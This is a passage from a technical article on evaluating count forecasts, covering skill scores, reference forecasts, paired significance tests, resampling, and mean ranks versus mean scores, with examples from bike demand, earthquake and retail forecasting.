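S_best is the score of the best forecast possible with the information available. At the busy site with k = 10, the constant forecast has an MAE of about 29.3 and the best possible one about 26.7. A forecaster with an MAE of 28 has a skill score of only 4%, but achieves half of the possible improvement.

Wheatcroft gives a version of this formula for probabilistic forecasts and warns that S_best is never known in practice. For counts, the overdispersed reference error can serve as an estimate of S_best, but a small mistake in that estimate can change the share a lot. If the evaluator estimates k as 11 instead of 10, the forecaster's share falls from 50% to 35%. With an estimate of 9 it rises to 104%, and with the Poisson reference error it falls to 6%. Since even a year of daily counts leaves a standard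 error of about 8% on k, the share is almost useless here. It works better when the gap between the reference forecast's score and S_best is large compared with the uncertainty in S_best.

Some scores don't suit ratios. The Poisson score f − y log f averages about −360 at the busy site for a forecast of 100, so a percentage improvement in it is meaningless. The Poisson deviance avoids this problem because it is never negative. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) also advise against skill scores based on the log score. Differences in log score are easier to interpret.

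### Choosing the reference forecast

A weak reference makes any forecast look skilful. Suppose that the predictable variation at the busy site repeats every week and that the noise is independent from week to week. The same perfect forecast then has these approximate skill scores:

| Reference forecast | Reference MAE, Poisson | Skill, Poisson | Reference MAE, k = 10 | Skill, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
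| Long-run mean | 14.4 | 45% | 29.3 | 9% |
| Same day last week | 11.3 | 29% | 37.8 | 29% |
| Average of the last four same weekdays | 8.9 | 11% | 29.9 | 11% |

With Poisson noise, the long-run mean is the weakest reference because it is the same for every weekday. With k = 10 it is the strongest, because last week's count is so noisy. Someone who predicted 100 calls every day would then have a skill score of about 22% against last week's count, without knowing which days are busy.

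The long-run mean does badly when the level changes. When travel collapsed during the period that Pang and colleagues studied in Shanghai, the historical average for each hour overshot total bike demand on the test days by 30%. Its MAE for the network total was 221 trips an hour, compared with 111 for a forecast that copied the same hour of the previous day. The statistical model's MAE was 50, which gives it a skill score of 77% against the historical average and 55% against the previous-day forecast. An average of recent days for each hour, with more weight on the latest days, is often a good compromise because it reduces noise but still follows changes in level.

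The best reference also depends on how far ahead the forecast extends and what people will use it for, according to the Solar Forecast Arbiter's *Benchmark Forecasts* page. Repeating the previous period's count is a natural reference for the next 15 minutes but usually a poor one for next week. *Mind the Baseline*, a study of ten possible baselines for COVID-19 and influenza forecasts, found that the choice of baseline profoundly affected the evaluation.

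If the forecasts are distributions, the reference forecast should also be a distribution. At the busy site with k = 10, the correct distribution has an RPS of 18.5, while a single forecast of 100 scores 26.2, so stating the uncertainty around the same mean is enough for a skill score of 29%. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) uses the distribution of all past counts as a baseline for intermittent demand. This baseline needs no model and already includes the overdispersion, so a forecaster can only beat it by knowing something about the particular period or by smoothing the past counts more sensibly.

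### A graph network and a copy of yesterday

Pang and colleagues also compared their statistical model with a graph network, a neural network that passes information between connected stations, from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They rebuilt the data from the same bike records and followed the earlier study's rules, with 17 days for training and 4 for testing. The errors are total absolute error divided by total demand:

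| Forecast of bike departures | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson reference | 0.240 | 0.170 | 0.121 |
| Statistical model | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.182 |
| Published graph network | 0.342 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Same period on the previous day | 0.408 | 0.322 | 0.261 |
| Previous period | 0.379 | 0.314 | 0.346 |
| Historical average | 0.429 | 0.374 | 0.340 |
| Historical average in the earlier study | 0.504 | 0.468 | 0.442 |

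At 60 minutes, a seasonal naive forecast, which copies the previous day's count, beat the graph network. The network's skill score was 30% against the earlier study's historical average, 9% against the stronger average that Pang and colleagues calculated, and −18% against the seasonal naive forecast. The statistical model's error was 16%, 28% and 41% lower than the network's at the three intervals.

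These gaps may partly reflect differences between the two studies. Pang and colleagues took the network's errors from the published results instead of rerunning it. Their data covered 336 station locations instead of 388, although the average counts per station agreed to within 4%. The network also used information on weather and surroundings that the statistical model didn't have, which should have helped it. The four test days ran from 29 December to 1 January, during an epidemic, so they are a poor guide to ordinary weeks.

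The comparison is better evidence against the earlier study's baselines than against neural networks in general. Pang and colleagues' own neural network had almost the same MAE as their statistical model, although it forecast too few trips.

### What a longer counting period can average out

The Poisson reference halves between 15 and 60 minutes because a period four times as long contains about four times as many events, and relative Poisson noise shrinks with the square root of the count. Errors in the rate don't shrink in this way if they affect the whole period. For a negative binomial count, the standard deviation as a share of the mean is

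√(1/μ + 1/k)

Only the first term depends on the number of events. At the busy site, spreading the 100 daily calls evenly over 24 hours gives these values:

| Counting period | Poisson | k = 10, new rate each day | k = 10, same rate all week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 49% | 58% | 58% |
| Day | 10% | 33% | 33% |
| Week | 4% | 13% | 32% |

Errors that change from day to day average out in a weekly total, but an error that lasts all week, such as one caused by an unexpected flu outbreak, does not.

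Comparing errors over several period lengths can therefore help show what kind of error remains. The graph network's relative error hardly fell between 15 and 60 minutes, which Pang and colleagues take as a sign that it missed systematic patterns. If count noise and errors in the rate are independent and roughly normal, their squares add, so an evaluator can subtract the square of the Poisson reference from the square of the total error. At all three intervals, this leaves an error of 14% to 16% for the statistical model and 24% to 28% for the network. The calculation is crude because it pools stations of very different sizes, but it suggests that both models had rate errors that lasted at least an hour, and that the network's were larger.

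### Testing paired differences

The usual way to test whether one forecast is really better than another starts with the difference between their scores in each period. If d is the average difference over T periods, the Diebold–Mariano test calculates

z = √T × d/σ

If the forecasts are equally good, z will lie outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time in a long record. The estimate of σ² has to allow for correlation between periods:

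σ² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_L)

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γ₁ is the covariance between differences one period apart, and so on up to L periods apart. When the differences are independent, only γ₀ matters, and the test becomes an ordinary paired test.

Even moderate correlation between days increases the number of days needed to detect a difference. Suppose that each day's difference has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, 0.09 with the day before that, and so on. The average difference then has 1.86 times the variance it would have if the days were independent. At the busy site with k = 10, detecting a 10% miss with squared error would take about 330 days instead of 176.

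Correlation between sites can matter even more. If same-day score differences at 25 sites have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the sites provide only about as much information as seven independent ones. A simple remedy is to add up the scores of all sites for each day and test the daily totals. Brehmer and colleagues did this with the forecasts for Italy's 8,993 cells, which left 5,514 daily differences. They set L to 6 because forecasts issued up to six days apart covered some of the same days.

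The difference between LRWA and LM, the two models with the best Poisson scores, was not significant (z = 1.17). LM's lead over FCM was also not significant. Its one-sided p-value, the chance of a lead at least that large if the models were equally good, was 0.06. SMA's lead over FCM was smaller but significant (p = 0.01), probably because SMA is a weighted average that includes FCM, so their scores tend to rise and fall together and the differences are less noisy.

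Brehmer and colleagues checked the test by constructing two equally good forecasters. Each day, they randomly assigned FCM to one forecaster and LG to the other. Across 400 repetitions, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. An older test that seismologists use gave the same rankings but estimated the variance incorrectly, so its p-values were unreliable.

Block resampling is an alternative that also gives confidence intervals for skill scores. The evaluator divides the record into overlapping blocks of consecutive periods, draws blocks at random with replacement until they make up a record of the original length, and recalculates the skill score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score varies. Each block has to be long enough to contain most of the correlation over time, and all sites from a period have to stay together. In the earthquake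 study of the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains, Alim used five-week blocks, kept all 17 cells together and drew 100,000 resamples. With only 2,000, the upper limit of the interval for the number of cell-weeks with three or more earthquakes changed by about one cell-week between runs. That was enough to change whether some results fell inside the interval.

In an example with forecasts of US growth, inflation and interest rates, Pohle and colleagues found that allowing for correlation over time roughly doubled the width of the intervals. They warn that block resampling still tends to understate the uncertainty when the correlation is strong and the record is short.

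Testing many sites separately raises the chance of a false finding. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, which makes each of the 20 intervals about 54% wider. Pohle and colleagues recommend this correction for time series because it is conservative, which partly offsets the underestimated variance.

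### An advantage that came from one week

Alim shows that a difference in average scores can be based on very little data. Over five test years, a neural network had a Poisson deviance 6.6% lower than a negative binomial regression with the same inputs. The network did better in all five years, and the difference was significant (p = 0.018). Unlike the regression, however, the network could also learn a separate typical level for each cell.

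When Alim gave the regression a separate constant for each cell, the network's advantage fell to 3.4% and was no longer significant (p = 0.57). The network did better in only two of the five years. The remaining advantage came from a single cell-week out of 4,420. That cell had no earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more from 2010 to 2019, so the regression estimated a rate of practically zero there, but two earthquakes occurred there in one week in April 2020. Without that cell-week, the network was 0.7% worse than the regression.

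The size of the penalty was partly arbitrary. The software raised any forecast below one-billionth to that value, which gave the cell-week a deviance of 81.7. A minimum of one-thousandth would have given 26.4. Pulling the cell's constant towards those of other cells would have avoided the problem, but Alim didn't test this.

Failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good. Alim calculated the smallest difference that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting, about 2.8 standard errors. For the comparison between the network and the standard aftershock model with a negative binomial distribution, this was 0.0045 in average log score over the 144 test weeks. The aftershock model was ahead by 0.0032 (p = 0.043). Alim reasonably treats the comparison as undecided, because the result is only just significant and 144 weeks are too few to reliably detect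 a difference of that size.

The results changed again on the later data, from January 2024 to September 2026. The network's deviance was 0.570, compared with 1.103 for the regression with separate constants. After a magnitude 7 earthquake in January 2024, the regression forecast as many as 685 earthquakes in a single cell-week, although the highest count ever observed was 45. From May 2024 onwards, the two models had similar scores.

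A few weeks again decided the comparison, but this time they revealed a real weakness in the regression. It is better to report the result with and without the most influential periods, and explain what happened in them, than to simply delete them. One large earthquake is enough to show that a model can fail badly, but it provides little evidence of how often the model will do so.

### Mean scores and mean ranks

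When there are thousands of series, evaluators often rank the forecasts within each series and average the ranks. This avoids having to scale the scores and keeps any single series from dominating the average. But the better forecast can have the worse average rank, even with an unlimited number of series.

Corani and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating 100,000 short test sets from a standard normal distribution. They compared the true distribution with one whose standard deviation was 15% too small. With two forecasts, the better one in each test set gets rank 1 and the other rank 2:

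| Observations per test set | Mean rank at the 90% quantile: true | Too narrow | Mean rank at the 99% quantile: true | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| 28 | 1.38 | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 1.29 | 1.71 | 1.37 | 1.63 |

The mean quantile score favoured the true distribution in every case, but the mean rank favoured the narrow distribution at the 90% quantile with 4 observations, and at the 99% quantile with both 4 and 28. With the continuous version of the RPS, which covers the whole distribution, the mean score and the mean rank both favoured the true distribution.

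Two-way ranks and mean scores can disagree because the score differences are skewed. The narrow distribution has a lower 99% quantile, so it gets a slightly better score whenever no observation exceeds that quantile. This happens in about 91% of test sets with four observations. In the rest, it usually receives a much larger penalty. Two-way ranks are based on which forecast wins more often, and so depend on the median difference, while the mean score also depends on the size of the rare losses. As the test sets get longer, more of them include such losses, and the two methods come to agree.

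The busy site shows the same effect with k = 10. A Poisson forecaster would give 117 calls as the 95% quantile, and the correct forecaster would give 160. The Poisson forecaster has the better quantile score on any day with 119 calls or fewer, which is about three days in four. But its average score is almost twice as bad (7.8 against 4.0) because it scores very badly on the remaining days.

Corani and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Poisson and negative binomial forecasts on 30,490 retail series from the M5 competition. At the 97.5% quantile, the Poisson forecasts had the better mean rank in short tests and the negative binomial forecasts had the better mean rank in longer ones. At the 99.5% quantile, the Poisson forecasts had the better mean rank at every test length up to the full 28 days. The negative binomial forecasts had the better mean scaled score at both quantiles,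 for every test length and all three scaling factors used.

Nobody knows the true distribution of these sales, so the M5 results alone can't prove that the mean scaled score was right. But they match the simulation, and the mean rank moved towards the negative binomial as the tests got longer. The negative binomial wasn't better for every purpose, since both methods chose the Poisson forecasts at the 75% and 83.5% quantiles.

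The mean score is the right quantity to estimate if the size of the losses matters, but the estimate can be noisy. An average over 30,490 series includes many rare losses, whereas one extreme forecast can determine the result when there are only 17 cells, as it did for Alim. Ranks are still useful for finding out how widely an improvement is shared, but they don't measure average loss.

Averaging skill scores across series brings a separate bias. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasts whose errors are independent and normally distributed. Their true skill score is zero, but the expected value of the squared-error skill score after N periods is

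1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

This is −25% after 10 periods and −7% after 30. The bias arises when the reference forecast happens to have a very small error by luck, because dividing by that error gives a large negative result. Averaging over a thousand sites makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the bias. The bias is smaller when both forecasts' errors share the same noise in the counts, as they usually do.

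Taking the geometric mean of the ratios S/S_ref removes the bias in this symmetrical example but doesn't solve the problem of skewed scores. In the simulation by Corani and colleagues, the geometric mean made the narrow distribution look 7% better than the true one at the 99% quantile with four observations. It is safer to add up the suitably scaled scores over all series and then calculate one skill score from the totals. For significance tests, Wheatcroft recommends resampling the differences in score instead of the skill scores.

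### When almost every difference is significant

Very large data sets have the opposite problem, because a test can detect differences too small to matter. The M5 test data contain more than 850,000 combinations of product, store and day. If all the score differences were independent, an average difference of 0.2% of their standard deviation would be significant. Corani and colleagues note that the Diebold–Mariano test tends to reject equal accuracy on large data sets even when the difference in mean scaled scores is small.

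Part of this apparent precision is false, because the data cover only 28 days and products in the same shops share the same weather and holidays. The Shanghai forecasts have a similar limitation. Averaging the statistical model and the neural network reduced the MAE by 3% and improved the forecasts at 87% of stations, with a p-value below 10^(−30). Because that p-value comes from comparing stations over the same six test days, it is strong evidence that the improvement was widespread on those days, but much weaker evidence about other weeks.

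Even a test that handles the correlation properly only checks whether the difference is exactly zero. When Pang and colleagues trained a neural network to correct the statistical model's forecasts, the correction reduced the MAE from 1.068 to 1.064. The improvement was statistically detectable across stations, but they judged it to be of no practical importance.

Corani and colleagues regard testing on large data sets as an open problem, and suggest Bayesian tests with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. An evaluator can apply the same idea to a confidence interval for the skill score. For example, a call service might decide in advance to replace its forecasting system only for an improvement of at least 2%. An interval from 0.3% to 0.8% would then mean that the new system is better but not worth adopting. An interval from −3% to 9% would mean that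 the service needs more data, and one from 4% to 7% would justify the change.
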